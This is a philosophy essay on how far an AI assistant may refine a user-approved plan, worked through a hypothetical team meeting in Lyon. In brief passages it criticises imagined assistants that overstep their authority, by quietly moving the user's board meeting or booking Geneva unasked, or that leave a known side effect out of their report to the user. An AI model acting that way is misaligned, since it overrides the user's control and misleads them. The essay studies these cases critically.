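The commitment in such a contract is mainly the contractor's commitment to the client. For Falcone and Castelfranchi, a contractor adopts a goal because the client has it, and only for as long as the client has it. If the user gives up the meeting, the assistant no longer has this reason to arrange it. The user can therefore withdraw freely, but the assistant can't, because it has committed itself to the user. In some cases the assistant should also help beyond its literal instructions, though how far it may go is a separate question.

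Their definition doesn't say that the client must help the contractor. Grosz and Kraus's treatment of "contracting out" supplies part of what is missing. Suppose Kate wants a mechanic to change her car's oil. She must believe that some action of hers, such as paying, will get the mechanic to do it, and she must intend to take that action. She must also intend that the mechanic be able to do the job. So if the mechanic is to change the oil on Monday afternoon, Kate can't plan to drive the car to a meeting then.

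The mechanic doesn't need a matching intention that Kate succeed in her plans, which is why Grosz and Kraus say that contracting is not in itself collaborative. Kate also doesn't need to know that the mechanic has a complete plan, since the mechanic's plan isn't under her control.

If approving the Lyon plan is like hiring a mechanic, the user must not get in the assistant's way, for example by cancelling the payment card while still expecting the assistant to rent a hall. The user must also answer any questions the assistant needs answered to do the job. If it can't book anything until it knows whether the budget covers hotel rooms, not answering would also stop the work.

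### Where the symmetry fails

Shared intention and joint commitment both treat the two parties alike. The friends who travel to Boston depend on each other in the same way, perhaps because neither would enjoy going alone, but the user and the assistant don't. The assistant should stop work if the user gives up the meeting, whereas the user will find another assistant or book the hall themselves if the assistant breaks down. The user's intention to hold the meeting would outlast the assistant's, so Bratman's fourth condition holds in only one direction.

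Shapiro raises a similar problem for larger groups. Suppose Abel, Baker and Charlie want to throw a party, and each is happy to go ahead if at least one of the others helps. None is indispensable, so none can think that the others' intentions depend on his. One could reply that a party thrown by two people is a different joint activity from one thrown by three, just as arranging the meeting with this assistant is a different activity from arranging it with another. But a user who wants the team to meet in Lyon has little reason to care about that difference.

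Marta and José can each rebuke the other, but the user and the assistant also differ in what they can demand. The user can complain if the assistant stops work. If the user ignores the assistant's questions, the delay harms the user and the team, but it is hard to say what the assistant has lost. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can have intentions, so they are unlikely to agree soon that it has a right to a reply.

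Other people may have such a claim. Gilbert's 2015 lecture mentions someone who regularly gives food to a homeless person near her house. She has never promised or even decided to continue, but the person has come to rely on her, and she may now be morally required to go on. The 20 people who have kept a week in March free are in a similar position. The user may be able to cancel without wronging the assistant, but still owe the team an apology or compensation for tickets they have bought.

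The Lyon case therefore fits open delegation best, with the user keeping authority over the terms they approved. The assistant has to pursue the meeting as its goal, stay within those terms, and tell the user if it can't continue. The user may call the plan off, but while it stands they should leave the assistant able to carry it out. The arrangement includes permission, because the assistant needs access to a payment card, but permission doesn't explain why the assistant should finish. Approval could create a more equal relation in other cases. For example, two colleagues who approve each other's halves of a conference plan may well have a shared intention and obligations to each other.

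### What recent work on AI delegation adds

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose rules for delegation among people and AI agents. They argue that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as splitting up a task. They say delegation is usually a one-way request. Like Falcone and Castelfranchi, they separate narrow tasks with strict specifications from open-ended ones, in which the agent may set its own sub-goals. In their framework, the person or agent delegating a task can change it, cancel it, or switch to another agent partway through.

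They nevertheless want contracts to protect both sides equally, with compensation if the delegator cancels and the option to renegotiate after unforeseen events. This makes sense when the work is done by a person or company that may have turned down other jobs. An assistant loses nothing comparable when the user cancels the Lyon meeting, but a caterer it has hired might. Cancellation terms therefore matter most where a chain of delegation reaches people, and an assistant that hires a caterer for the user should find out what cancelling would cost.

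Tomašev and colleagues also see a danger in obedience. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations for the range of instructions that people carry out without question. For current AI systems, they say, safety filters and system instructions set this range, and a model complies with anything that doesn't clearly violate them. When one agent delegates to another, which delegates to a third, a small misunderstanding can pass down the whole chain. They want agents to notice when a request is harmless but so ambiguous that they should challenge it or check with a person.

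Suppose two of the 20 people live in Dublin and can't reach Lyon by train without also taking a ferry. An assistant that simply obeyed "bring people by train" might book them a journey of a day or more each way. A better one would ask whether the user had meant to include them. Asking goes against Shapiro's picture of authority, in which bargaining by the crew is inappropriate once the captain has given an order.

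Tomašev and colleagues draw on aviation to explain why the crew should sometimes speak up. Pilots and safety researchers use "authority gradient" for a gap in rank or experience wide enough to impede communication. The senior person may leave too much out of the instructions, and the junior person may not dare to question them. A language model could behave like the junior person because of sycophancy, its tendency to go along with whoever gives the instructions.

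Tomašev and colleagues also propose that a delegator hand over a task only if someone can verify the result precisely, and otherwise divide it into smaller parts until someone can. This works for the budget, because receipts will show whether the total is under 10,000 euros. It works less well for whether a hall suits the team, because that is a matter of taste even if the user divides the task further. For highly subjective tasks, they expect that a person will typically have to state their preferences and give feedback several times. A user who approves a plan that leaves the choice of hall open should therefore expect questions about it and be available to answer them.

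## Which later refinements stay within the approved plan?

An assistant working under open delegation makes most of the decisions itself but has to stay within the terms the user approved. It therefore needs a way to tell a refinement from a revision, which changes something the plan had already settled. Renting a hall in Lyon is clearly a refinement, and moving the meeting to Lisbon is clearly a revision. Other choices are harder to classify, such as renting a hall that costs less than the limit set for it but uses up money needed for the trains.

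### Counting completions

The Lyon plan has 24 completions if we leave the trains aside, because there are three halls, four pairs of days and two caterers. If the assistant picks a hall, 8 remain. Picking the days as well leaves 2, and choosing a caterer leaves 1. Each of these decisions only removes completions, whereas moving the meeting to Lisbon adds completions that the original plan excluded.

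Let P be the plan before a decision, P′ the plan after it, and C(P) the set of P's completions. Then:

- P′ refines P if C(P′) ⊆ C(P) and C(P′) is not empty.
- P′ revises P if C(P′) contains a completion that C(P) does not.

A decision that fills one gap can still be a revision. "Lisbon, on 8 and 9 March" settles the days but also changes the city. If C(P′) is empty, the decision is a dead end. It changes nothing already in the plan but leaves no way to finish it, so somebody will have to revise the plan later.

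This definition is a reconstruction that Bratman doesn't state himself, but it fits what he says. He writes that people are under rational pressure to fill in their plans in ways that are "by one's lights co-possible", which is roughly the condition that some completion must remain. The ban on bringing back excluded completions serves part of the purpose of his norm of stability.

In the 1990s, AI planning researchers made a closely related argument, that most planning programs work by refinement. Such a program starts with every possible sequence of actions and adds constraints until only sequences that reach the goal remain. A partial plan is a set of constraints, and its "candidates" are all the sequences that satisfy them. In one example, a rocket has to carry two packages from Earth to the Moon. A partial plan for this has four steps: loading package A, loading package B, flying, and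 unloading package A. It also requires the rocket to stay on Earth until B is aboard. Taking the steps in that order is a candidate, but loading A and flying before loading B is not, because the rocket leaves without B.

These researchers usually want a refinement to be "complete", meaning it loses no solutions. The program can split the possibilities into branches, explore one, and go back to another if the first fails. An assistant that rents a hall gives up every completion that uses a different hall, and it may lose a deposit if it goes back. The definition above therefore still treats refinement as narrowing but requires only that at least one completion survive. Grosz and Kraus also call collaborative planning a refinement process, though they use the word more loosely. Their agents may have to revise a partial plan because a belief turns out to be false or the world changes.

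### Why the wording is not enough

A planning program can stop at any candidate that reaches the goal, because its designer has put everything that matters into the goal and the constraints. A user who approves four lines of text has not done this. Candidates can also include actions that aren't in the plan. The rocket's crew could unload package B as well as A without violating any constraint, and an assistant could spend the leftover money on a brass band and still satisfy all four lines of the Lyon plan.

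Suppose a separate budget covers food and hotel rooms, so the 10,000 euros only need to cover the hall and the trains. Return tickets cost 225 euros each, or 4,500 euros for 20 people. The three halls cost 4,800, 5,400 and 5,900 euros. The assistant can see in the calendar that the user has a board meeting in Paris on Wednesday 10 March. The user wants the team to spend most of the two days working in small groups, and the cheapest hall is a lecture theatre with fixed seats.

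If the assistant compares each choice only with the line of the plan that concerns it, all 24 combinations pass. The user would accept just four of them. To find those four, the assistant can put these questions to each choice:

1. Does it fit what the plan states?
2. Does it leave a workable way of taking the steps still to come?
3. Does it mesh with the approver's other plans, as far as the agent knows them?
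4. Does it serve the end for which the approver accepted this step?

The definition by completions covers what the plan states and what remains workable. The requirements of mesh and service to an end also rule out some completions that the wording allows. Whether the user has accepted the side effects of a choice is a separate question.

### The stated terms and the remaining steps

A hall in Lyon fits the plan and a hall in Lille doesn't, but even this test can require judgement. Villeurbanne is a separate town that borders Lyon and shares its metro. The plan doesn't specify whether a hall there counts as being in Lyon, so the assistant has to decide how literally to read "Lyon".

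The 5,400-euro hall is under the 6,000-euro limit and, with the trains, brings the total to 9,900 euros, so it passes both tests. The 5,900-euro hall is also under the hall limit, but it would bring the total to 10,400 euros, which is over the 10,000-euro budget. The assistant could sign the contract without yet breaking any line of the plan, because it would not have bought the train tickets. It would then have 4,100 euros left for them, enough for 18 people, and would have to leave two people behind, exceed the budget or change how people travel. The mistaken choice of hall would therefore force a revision of the plan, but only when the assistant came to buy the tickets.

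The error is easy to miss because the 5,900-euro hall and the budget are weakly consistent in Bratman's sense. Both would be possible if tickets cost 200 euros each. But the assistant believes that tickets cost 225 euros, so the hall and the budget are not strongly consistent. A completion should count only if the agent could carry it out given what it believes. Ruling out this hall reduces the number of combinations from 24 to 16.

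The assistant can apply this test without listing every completion, by adding the price of the hall to the lowest price it has found for everything else. With trains at 4,500 euros, the effective limit for the hall is 5,500 euros, whatever limit the plan states. The 5,400-euro hall leaves 100 euros to spare, or 5 euros a ticket. If fares rose by more than that between the two purchases, the assistant would be unable to complete the plan, even though its choice of hall had passed the test. It would be safer to hold the hall provisionally, buy the tickets, and then sign the contract.

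### Mesh

In Bratman's example, friends who travel to Boston together need sub-plans that mesh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses another of his examples, in which two people each intend that they paint a house together, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. Either colour would be a good way to fill in the plan, but no house could satisfy both sub-plans, so the two people don't yet share an intention to paint it.

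The lecture *Joint Action* offers a practical test for mesh, which is whether both people can act in a way that carries out both sub-plans and violates neither. The painters' sub-plans fail to mesh because they have no completion in common.

In the Lyon case, the wording allows 9–10 March and 10–11 March, but either would require the user to be in Lyon and Paris at once. Only 8–9 March and 11–12 March mesh with the board meeting, which reduces the 16 combinations to 8.

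This goes beyond Bratman's use of the idea because the board meeting isn't a sub-plan of the Lyon meeting, and the user and the assistant aren't equals. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman 2008) limits his account to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others, such as two people singing a duet. It doesn't cover an orchestra with a conductor or a school trip led by a teacher. The requirement of mesh therefore needs a different basis here, and delegation provides one. The assistant has taken on the user's goal of holding the meeting, and the user has to be there, so a date that keeps the user away defeats part of that goal.

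The difference in authority also affects who has to give way. Two painters who disagree about colour have to bargain, and either may change their mind. If the assistant's dates conflict with the user's board meeting, the assistant should pick other dates or ask the user, and not expect the user to move the meeting.

Shapiro gives an example of people getting round a conflict without achieving mesh. Two people are cooking dinner, and one plans to deglaze a pan with water while the other thinks they should use wine. When the first cook isn't looking, the second replaces the water in the measuring cup with wine, which the first then pours into the pan. They have cooked dinner, but not in the way the first cook planned. An assistant with access to the user's calendar could do something similar by moving the board meeting to 12 March. The two events would no longer clash, but only because the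 assistant had changed the user's plan to suit its own.

Plans can also fit together by luck. Suppose the assistant never looks at the calendar and chooses 11 and 12 March because the hall costs less on those days. The user has no complaint about this booking, but has little reason to trust the next one. Bratman requires each party to intend that the sub-plans mesh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who would do nothing about a conflict if one arose lack the cooperative attitude that shared activity needs.

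Ludwig (2015) argues in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* that requiring sub-plans to mesh perfectly would be too strict. In his example, Sue and Jake agree to paint half a house each, starting on opposite sides and working clockwise. Because of a misunderstanding, Jake starts some way further round than Sue expects. Each paints until reaching the place where the other began. Their sub-plans don't mesh in every detail, but they still paint the house together intentionally. Ludwig concludes that a shared intention needs a margin for error, but admits that it is unclear how large this should be.

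The same is true of an assistant. If the user had vaguely planned to catch the 8.00 train and the assistant books the 8.30, it hasn't necessarily departed from the plan. A reasonable test is whether the user can still carry out their other plans without giving up anything they care about. A half-hour delay will usually pass this test, but not if it makes the user miss a board meeting.

### The end the step serves

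An assistant could check the user's calendar carefully and still be of little help. *Joint Action* describes Ayesha and Ahmed, who can each tilt a table along only one axis. One wants a ball to hit a blue cross and the other wants it to hit a red square. Their sub-plans mesh, since both can succeed. But each treats the other's intentions only as constraints to work around or opportunities to exploit, so the lecturer concludes that they are not acting as one.

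An assistant with the same attitude might find days when the user is free and then book the cheapest hall, the lecture theatre at 4,800 euros, which brings the total to 9,300. It is in Lyon, within both limits and available on the right days, but 20 people can't easily work in small groups in rows of fixed seats. The user accepted "rent a venue" as a step towards getting this work done, so the lecture theatre fails the fourth test. That leaves four combinations, all in the 5,400-euro hall, with two possible pairs of days and two caterers.

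The assistant can apply this test only if it knows what the step is for. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that a contractor helps effectively only if it considers the larger plan behind the task, along with the client's goals and interests. The four lines of the Lyon plan don't mention small groups. If the user mentioned small groups during planning and then cleared the conversation, the assistant can no longer tell that the lecture theatre is a poor choice.

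A single step may also serve several purposes. The user might have accepted "bring people by train" because trains emit less, or because people can work together on the way. A train that leaves at five in the morning would serve the first purpose but probably not the second. It would help if the plan gave a short reason for each step, such as "by train, so that people can work together on the way". If the reason is missing and the options differ a lot, the assistant should ask the user.

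### Help that breaks the plan

Sometimes an option serves the user's ends well but conflicts with what the plan states. Suppose return flights to Lyon cost 180 euros each, or 3,600 for everyone. Flying would save 900 euros and make even the 5,900-euro hall affordable, for a total of 9,500. Everyone would still get to Lyon, but the plan states that they will travel by train, so flying would replace a settled step.

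Suppose also that the assistant finds a venue in Geneva rather than Lyon. It costs 5,000 euros, has several small rooms for group work, and is easy to reach by train. It would suit the purpose of the meeting better than any of the halls in Lyon.

Falcone and Castelfranchi have a vocabulary for such cases. They distinguish several levels of help according to how the contractor's actions relate to what the client delegated:

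- In literal help, the contractor does exactly what the client delegated, such as renting a hall in Lyon.
- In overhelp, it does more without changing the client's plan. It might also send everyone directions from the station.
- In critical help, it achieves the results the client wanted but changes the plan or action.
- In critical overhelp, it changes the plan and also does more than the client asked.
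- In hyper-critical help, it pursues goals or interests that the client had not taken into account. It neither carries out the delegated action nor fully achieves the delegated results.

A later paper, Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* (2000), also lists "sub help", where the contractor provides less than the client delegated.

Flying is critical help, because it gets the 20 people to Lyon by a different method. Geneva is harder to classify, because it depends on how one describes the task. If the user delegated organising a good team meeting, choosing Geneva achieves that result and improves on it, which makes it critical overhelp. If the user delegated organising a meeting in Lyon, choosing Geneva would not achieve the delegated result. It would then be hyper-critical help if the assistant did it to serve an interest the user had overlooked,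 such as shorter journeys for most of the team.

Falcone and Castelfranchi think a client normally welcomes such help, because the contractor is trying to help and the client has explicitly or implicitly entitled it to take this kind of initiative. But they also give reasons a client might object. A change to one part of a plan may interfere with what other people are doing. In the Lyon case, a colleague may already have reserved hotel rooms there. The client may also know that the new action won't have the results the contractor expects. For example, the user may have been to the Geneva venue and found it too noisy for group work. The contractor may also lack the role or standing to make the change, however good it is.

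These objections all weigh heavily against an assistant that replaces the Lyon plan by booking Geneva on its own, because it often doesn't know what others have arranged or what the user knows about Geneva. They are much weaker against an assistant that only suggests Geneva, because a suggestion leaves the Lyon plan in place. Falcone and Castelfranchi allow for this difference when they write that a helpful agent may either propose a different plan or directly execute it.

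The user hasn't approved Geneva. They might have if they had known about it, which is a good reason for the assistant to suggest it, and asking takes one message. The user's purposes can rule out options that the wording allows, like the lecture theatre, but the assistant needs the user's permission to add options that the wording excludes, even if they serve those purposes.

### How much discretion does the user's trust allow?

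Philosophers of law have long asked how much freedom an agent should have to interpret a plan. In *Legality* (2011), Shapiro treats laws as plans that some people make and others apply. Laws are never complete, so judges and officials have to interpret them, and some ways of reading a text give them more freedom than others. Shapiro proposes that their freedom should match the trust the planners placed in them.

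*Whom Should You Trust?* (Crocker 2011), a review of the book, describes how this works. An interpreter first asks what competence and character a way of reading the plan would require, and then how far the planners believed that people in the interpreter's position had these qualities. Assuming the planners were right about this, the interpreter adopts the way of reading that best serves their objectives. For example, the United States Congress can regulate air pollution in great detail, or pass a broad law and leave officials to work out the rest. A broad law shows more trust in the officials, who should then have more freedom in applying it.

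Shapiro doesn't let interpreters decide how trustworthy they are. This is a sensible rule for AI agents too, since an overconfident assistant would otherwise give itself the widest discretion. In the Lyon plan, the user left the choice of hall open but accepted separate spending limits for the hall and the total. This suggests the user trusts the assistant to judge halls but wants firmer control over money. So the assistant may choose freely between two suitable halls but should read the spending limits strictly.

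The proposal rests on what Shapiro calls the logic of planning. A plan exists to settle certain questions, so nobody should have to answer those questions again to find out what the plan means. If the assistant read "Lyon" as "Lyon, or somewhere better", it would have to compare Lyon with Geneva, Lisbon and every other city before it could apply the plan, and the plan was supposed to make that comparison unnecessary. The assistant can still compare halls by how well they suit group work, because the plan never settled which hall to rent.

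Shapiro also thinks a plan should leave less discretion when it settles a conflict between the people who made it. If the 10,000-euro limit were a hard-won compromise between the team's manager and the finance director, the assistant should be slow to decide that a cost falls outside it.

Crocker values Shapiro's emphasis on trust but thinks Shapiro really describes an economy of distrust, in which planners restrict people they can't rely on. Crocker thinks this makes plans too rigid. He would rather treat a constitution as a "revisable rough guide", and he doesn't see why those who carry out a plan should defer to how much its makers once trusted them instead of to what they have learned since.

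This objection is weaker for the Lyon plan than for a constitution. The framers of the American constitution are dead and amending their work is very difficult, whereas the user can answer a message the same day. An assistant can therefore interpret the plan strictly and still benefit from experience, by reporting what it has learned and asking for a change. The objection is somewhat stronger when the user can't be reached and the assistant can't wait. Shapiro's view is also less rigid than it may sound. A review in Law & Liberty quotes him as saying that the creators of plans "necessarily delegate a certain degree of interpretive freedom to their audience".

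Crocker's other objections are harder to answer. He points out that attitudes of trust can be as unclear as the text they are meant to explain. The Lyon plan doesn't mention non-refundable deposits. The user may trust the assistant to decide about them, but may just as well never have thought about them. An assistant that treats every omission as trust will give itself more discretion than the user intended.

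He also asks whose attitudes count, since many people have helped to make and change a legal system. The same question arises when one party writes a plan and another approves it. The assistant drafted the Lyon plan, including the two separate limits, so those limits may reflect how the assistant writes plans more than what the user trusts it to do. The user's attitude should be decisive because the user's approval gave the plan its authority, but clicking "approve" is weak evidence of that attitude.

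The permission mode a user chooses for a coding agent is somewhat better evidence. Someone who lets the agent work alone has shown more trust than someone who checks every edit. But one setting covers every kind of decision, and Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that trust has several dimensions. A client may trust a contractor to find a workable plan but not to choose between plans, or to do the work but not to check it, and should delegate accordingly. A plan could record the user's trust line by line, as in "Hall: your choice. City: ask me first. Deposits: up to 500 euros." The user could read this in a few seconds, and the assistant would no longer have to guess which decisions it may make.

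### Choices that pass one at a time

Even if every choice passes on its own, the user may reject the combination. This happens most simply when the assistant checks its choices separately. Suppose it has one program choose the hall and another choose the trains, and each compares only its own choice with the approved plan. The first finds that the hall's price of 5,900 euros is under the 6,000-euro limit, and the second finds that the trains' price of 4,500 euros is well within the total budget of 10,000. Together, though, the choices cost 10,400 euros. The 5,900-euro hall had already made the plan unworkable, but the first program missed this because it never checked the price of the trains.

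Bratman's norm of consistency deals with this problem for a single planner because it applies to all of the planner's intentions together. Bratman calls this requirement agglomeration in his 2008 paper, and he thinks there is a similar one for people who act together. Their intentions should fit into one consistent social plan that also specifies the necessary means in time. Each of the two programs therefore has to check its choice against the current plan, including whatever the other has chosen and the expected cost of the remaining steps.

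If the assistant checks every choice in this way, the finished plan will satisfy the text that the user approved, however many refinements the assistant makes. This follows from the definition by completions, because when P″ refines P′ and P′ refines P, every completion of P″ is also a completion of P.

Staying within the plan does not guarantee that the user will like the result. Suppose the participants would normally leave home for an 8 a.m. train and the first day's session, in a central hall, would end at 6 p.m., making a 10-hour day. The assistant is considering three changes, none of which the plan rules out. A 6 a.m. train would be cheaper but add 2 hours to the day. Finishing at 8 p.m. would also add 2 hours, but allow an earlier end on the second day. A quieter hall outside the centre would add a 45-minute journey back to the hotel.

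Suppose the user would accept a day of up to 14 hours. Any one of these changes is acceptable, and so is any pair, since the longest pair, the early train and the late finish, makes a day of exactly 14 hours. All three together make a day of 14 hours and 45 minutes, which is over the limit. An assistant that checked only whether the user would mind each change, or each pair of changes, would still approve all three.

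Small substitutions can cause similar trouble. The user may not mind a hall five minutes further from the station if it saves 50 euros. If the assistant makes ten such swaps, comparing each hall only with the previous one, it will have saved 500 euros and put the meeting 50 minutes further away. It can avoid this by comparing every new option with the outline the user had in mind when approving the plan, as far as it knows that outline.

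Often the assistant won't know, because users seldom state how long a day they would tolerate and may not have decided. It can then show the user its combined choices before it makes the first booking that would be costly to cancel. In a summary such as "8 and 9 March, 6 a.m. train, hall 45 minutes from the hotel, finish at 8 p.m., total 9,900 euros", each choice fits the plan, but the user can see that the first day is too long.

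## Does approving a plan include accepting its side effects?

A choice can stay within an approved plan and still harm people not mentioned in it. Suppose the Lyon train tickets come out of a travel budget that several teams share, with 4,500 euros left for 2027. Twenty return tickets at 225 euros each use up all of it. The sales team, which has nothing to do with the Lyon meeting, then has to cancel the 700-euro trip it had hoped to make to a trade fair in Turin in October.

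The tests for refinements don't rule out cancelling the Turin trip, because the trip isn't in the approved plan or among the user's own plans, and losing it doesn't make the Lyon meeting any less useful. To decide whether the user agreed to the cancellation, we need to know what people intend when they choose something that has a downside.

### Intended and expected effects

Bratman (1987) distinguishes the effects an agent intends from those it merely expects. His main example, which Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reprints, concerns two wartime pilots. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school and kill the children inside to terrorise the enemy's population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that this will also destroy the school next door and kill the children. He has worried about this a lot, but has concluded that destroying the plant matters more. Both pilots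 expect the children to die, but on Bratman's view only Terror Bomber intends their deaths.

Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, goes through the three marks that Bratman uses to tell the pilots apart:

- An intended effect sets further problems of means. Terror Bomber has to work out what time of day to attack and which bombs will kill the children. Strategic Bomber has to solve such problems only for the plant.
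- An intended effect rules out conflicting options. If moving some troops would lead the enemy to evacuate the children, Terror Bomber can't order the move while keeping his plan. Strategic Bomber can.
- The agent adjusts its conduct to secure an intended effect. If Terror Bomber learns in mid-air that the children have moved to another school, he will try to follow them. Strategic Bomber will still fly to the plant.

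By these marks, an ordinary user doesn't intend the sales team to lose its trip. If fares fell to 190 euros, the Lyon tickets would cost 3,800 euros and leave 700 for Turin, and the user would be happy for the sales team to go. A manager who wanted to keep the sales team at home might approve the same plan, but would have to find another way to use up the 700 euros if fares fell.

The same cancellation could also be a means. Suppose the finance department has already reserved 700 euros for Turin. The assistant can't buy all 20 tickets until somebody releases that money, so it has to work out how to get it released. Getting the trip cancelled would then be a step in the assistant's plan, and the assistant couldn't honestly describe it to the user as a side effect.

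Philosophers often use the two pilots to support the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing a harm as a side effect can be permissible even where causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. Bratman is mainly interested in the psychology. Di Nucci argues that the example does little to support the doctrine. Suppose both pilots believe that killing the children and destroying the plant would each weaken the enemy. In that case, Terror Bomber set out to kill children when he thought destroying the plant would do just as well, which is enough to condemn him without the doctrine. If the pilots instead have different beliefs, Strategic Bomber might have bombed the school himself had he thought it would work.

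Di Nucci notes that the three marks distinguish the pilots however we fill in these details. We can therefore use the marks to identify what belongs to someone's plan, but not to excuse its side effects, since the sales team loses its trip whether or not the user intended it.

### The package deal problem

Strategic Bomber took the children's deaths into account when he decided. He compared a future in which the plant and the school are both destroyed with one in which both are left standing, and he chose the first. Bratman's problem of the package deal is to explain why Strategic Bomber doesn't intend everything in the scenario he chose.

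Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, presents the problem as a conflict between three plausible claims:

- A fully rational person can foresee an important side effect of an action without intending it.
- If a fully rational person considers such a side effect while deliberating and goes ahead, they decide to bring it about.
- People intend whatever they decide to do.

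Bratman rejects the third claim. He keeps the second because he thinks clear-headed people choose between whole scenarios. Someone who has seriously considered the effect on the sales team should see that the choice is between Lyon without Turin and some other arrangement. Otherwise they risk what Bratman calls "Divide and Ignore", in which a person notices an option's drawbacks but doesn't weigh them together with the option when choosing.

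Bratman holds that people can intend less than they choose, because a choice concludes deliberation while an intention guides what they think and do next. He adds that people's standing policies can keep a side effect out of their intentions. For example, a policy against killing innocents would conflict with intending the children's deaths.

Gilbert Harman and Stewart Goetz reject the second claim instead. They think it is enough for a person to believe that the side effect will happen. Harman's reason is that a person can keep track of side effects through beliefs, without complicating their decisions. Goetz holds that a decision includes only the features that count in its favour.

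Rozeboom replies with the example of a father who can't both attend a job interview and collect his child from school. He decides to go to the interview, but he is so uncomfortable with the choice that he merely predicts he won't collect the child. He has the right belief, but he hasn't settled the question he was deliberating about. To settle it, he would have to become willing to leave the child uncollected.

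Rozeboom agrees with Bratman about which claim to give up, but finds two gaps in Bratman's explanation. First, a person can avoid "Divide and Ignore" by forming a belief about the whole scenario, without having to choose the whole scenario. Second, the appeal to policies covers too few cases. If a user has no policy about other teams' travel, nothing excludes the cancellation from what they intend, so they would apparently intend it.

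Rozeboom's alternative starts earlier, during deliberation. Someone considering an action already has a conditional intention to do it for a certain end if they decide on it. The user's might be "buy the train tickets to get everyone to Lyon, if I decide to". Once the user decides, the condition is met and the intention becomes an ordinary one. It includes the tickets and the meeting but not the cancellation. The decision also includes the drawbacks that the user had to become willing to bear.

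Peet (2023), in *Contrastive Intentions*, objects to both accounts. Peet argues that policies allow exceptions, and that a person who knowingly acts against a policy doesn't become consistent just by leaving the effect that violates it out of their intention. Peet also finds it hard to accept Rozeboom's claim that intentions are not the conclusions of practical reasoning.

Peet proposes that people can intend one thing rather than another without being committed to it in general. In his example, a billionaire pays Ben to pump poisonous gas into a house. Ben discovers a family inside and reluctantly carries on. Peet says that Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, but doesn't intend to kill them rather than let them live. If they escaped, he wouldn't try to stop them. Similarly, the user intends for the sales team to lose its trip rather than for the Lyon team to go without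 tickets, but doesn't intend for the sales team to lose its trip rather than for both teams to travel.

This lets Peet keep versions of all three claims, but it requires a more complicated notion of intention. For approval, the dispute matters less than the view Rozeboom and Peet share, that someone who considers a bad side effect and goes ahead accepts it, whether or not they intend it. Rozeboom compares this willingness with giving consent, and Peet says that we accept the whole situation "however grudgingly".

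### Doing something intentionally without intending it

Even if the user didn't intend the cancellation, the sales team might say that the user cancelled its trip intentionally. Bratman thinks a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it. In the passage that Di Nucci quotes, Bratman writes, "I do not deny that Strategic Bomber kills the children intentionally."

Bratman argued in 1984 against what he calls the Simple View, that doing something intentionally always requires intending to do it. The player with two linked video games is one counterexample, since he can hit a target intentionally without strictly intending to hit it. Another is a man who runs a marathon knowing that it will wear down his sneakers. He looks for a way to reach the track by 9 a.m., because he intends to be there, but he doesn't look for ways to wear down his sneakers. If the sneakers are a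 family heirloom, and he notices the damage as he runs but carries on, Bratman thinks he wears them down intentionally.

Bratman explains the difference between doing something intentionally and intending to do it by how we use the two ideas. We classify actions as intentional partly to identify what people are responsible for, and people can't escape responsibility for a harm they foresaw by saying they didn't want it. We attribute intentions to explain how people reason and to predict what they will do. If we said the runner intended to wear down his sneakers, we would wrongly expect him to keep checking the soles and to speed up the damage if they were wearing too slowly.

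Whether people call a side effect intentional also depends greatly on whether they think it is good or bad, as Knobe found in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*. The sales team may therefore be quick to say that the user cancelled its trip intentionally. If its members had been dreading Turin, they might be slower to say that the user had intentionally spared them the trip. So people's use of "intentionally" is a poor guide to what was in the plan.

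According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person brings about a side effect intentionally only if they foresaw or desired it as a consequence of something they did intend. A user who had never heard of the Turin trip therefore didn't cancel it intentionally, even though the tickets they approved used up the money for it.

### Who foresaw the cancelled trip?

If the cancellation is only a side effect, it is not part of the approved plan, even if someone foresaw it, so the assistant does not have to bring it about. If fares fall or the finance department finds more money, the assistant can let the sales team travel without revising anything the user approved.

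Whether the user accepted the cancellation is a separate question. In Bratman's examples, the person who foresees a bad side effect also decides whether to accept it. But when a user approves an assistant's plan, the assistant may know about a bad side effect that the user never considers.

Suppose the user foresaw the cancellation, because the assistant's proposal noted that the tickets would use up the travel budget and the user knew that the Turin trip depended on that budget. If they thought about this and approved the plan, they accepted the cancellation and can't fairly blame the assistant for it later. If they instead avoided thinking about it, like the father with the job interview, and told themselves that Turin was the finance department's problem, then on Rozeboom's account they failed to settle the matter fully. Even so, they could hardly complain that the assistant had kept it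 from them.

The user's acceptance doesn't bind the sales team. It settles whether the user or the assistant is responsible for the cost, but not whether the user had the right to spend an entire shared budget on one meeting.

Now suppose only the assistant foresaw the cancellation. While preparing the plan, it read the budget and worked out that the Turin trip would have to be cancelled, but it left this out of the four lines it showed the user. The user chose a scenario in which 20 people go to Lyon and nobody else loses anything. If believing that a side effect will happen isn't enough for accepting it, as Rozeboom argues, a user who doesn't even know about the side effect can't have accepted it. The assistant's weighing of the two trips can't replace the user's, because the user never handed over the decision about Turin.

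By asking the assistant to do the research, the user plausibly accepted minor side effects, such as a quiet office for two days, which nobody would expect a plan to list. It is much less plausible that the user accepted a side effect that might have changed their decision. The assistant should state such effects before asking for approval. A line such as "This uses the whole 2027 travel budget, so sales would lose Turin" would be enough, provided the user reads it. If the user clicks "approve" without reading it, the assistant has given notice, but the user may not have weighed the effect.

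A later refinement could also cause the cancellation. Suppose that when the user approves the plan, slower trains are available at 190 euros a head, which leaves enough money for both trips. In January the assistant picks direct trains at 225 euros. This fits everything the plan states, including its spending limits, but the sales team loses its trip. Nobody had chosen the direct trains when the user approved the plan, so approving "bring people by train" didn't amount to accepting the cancellation, unless the user had considered that the assistant might pick the more expensive trains and was content with the result.

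When 225 euros is the lowest fare, the sales team loses its trip however the assistant carries out the plan. But in this case, the assistant can save the trip by choosing the slower trains, without needing permission to change the plan. Bratman's norms don't require it to choose them, because either choice leaves the plan consistent and coherent. The reasons to choose them are the sales team's interests and what the user would probably want. If the direct trains save everyone several hours, the user might reasonably prefer them, but the assistant should ask before buying the tickets.

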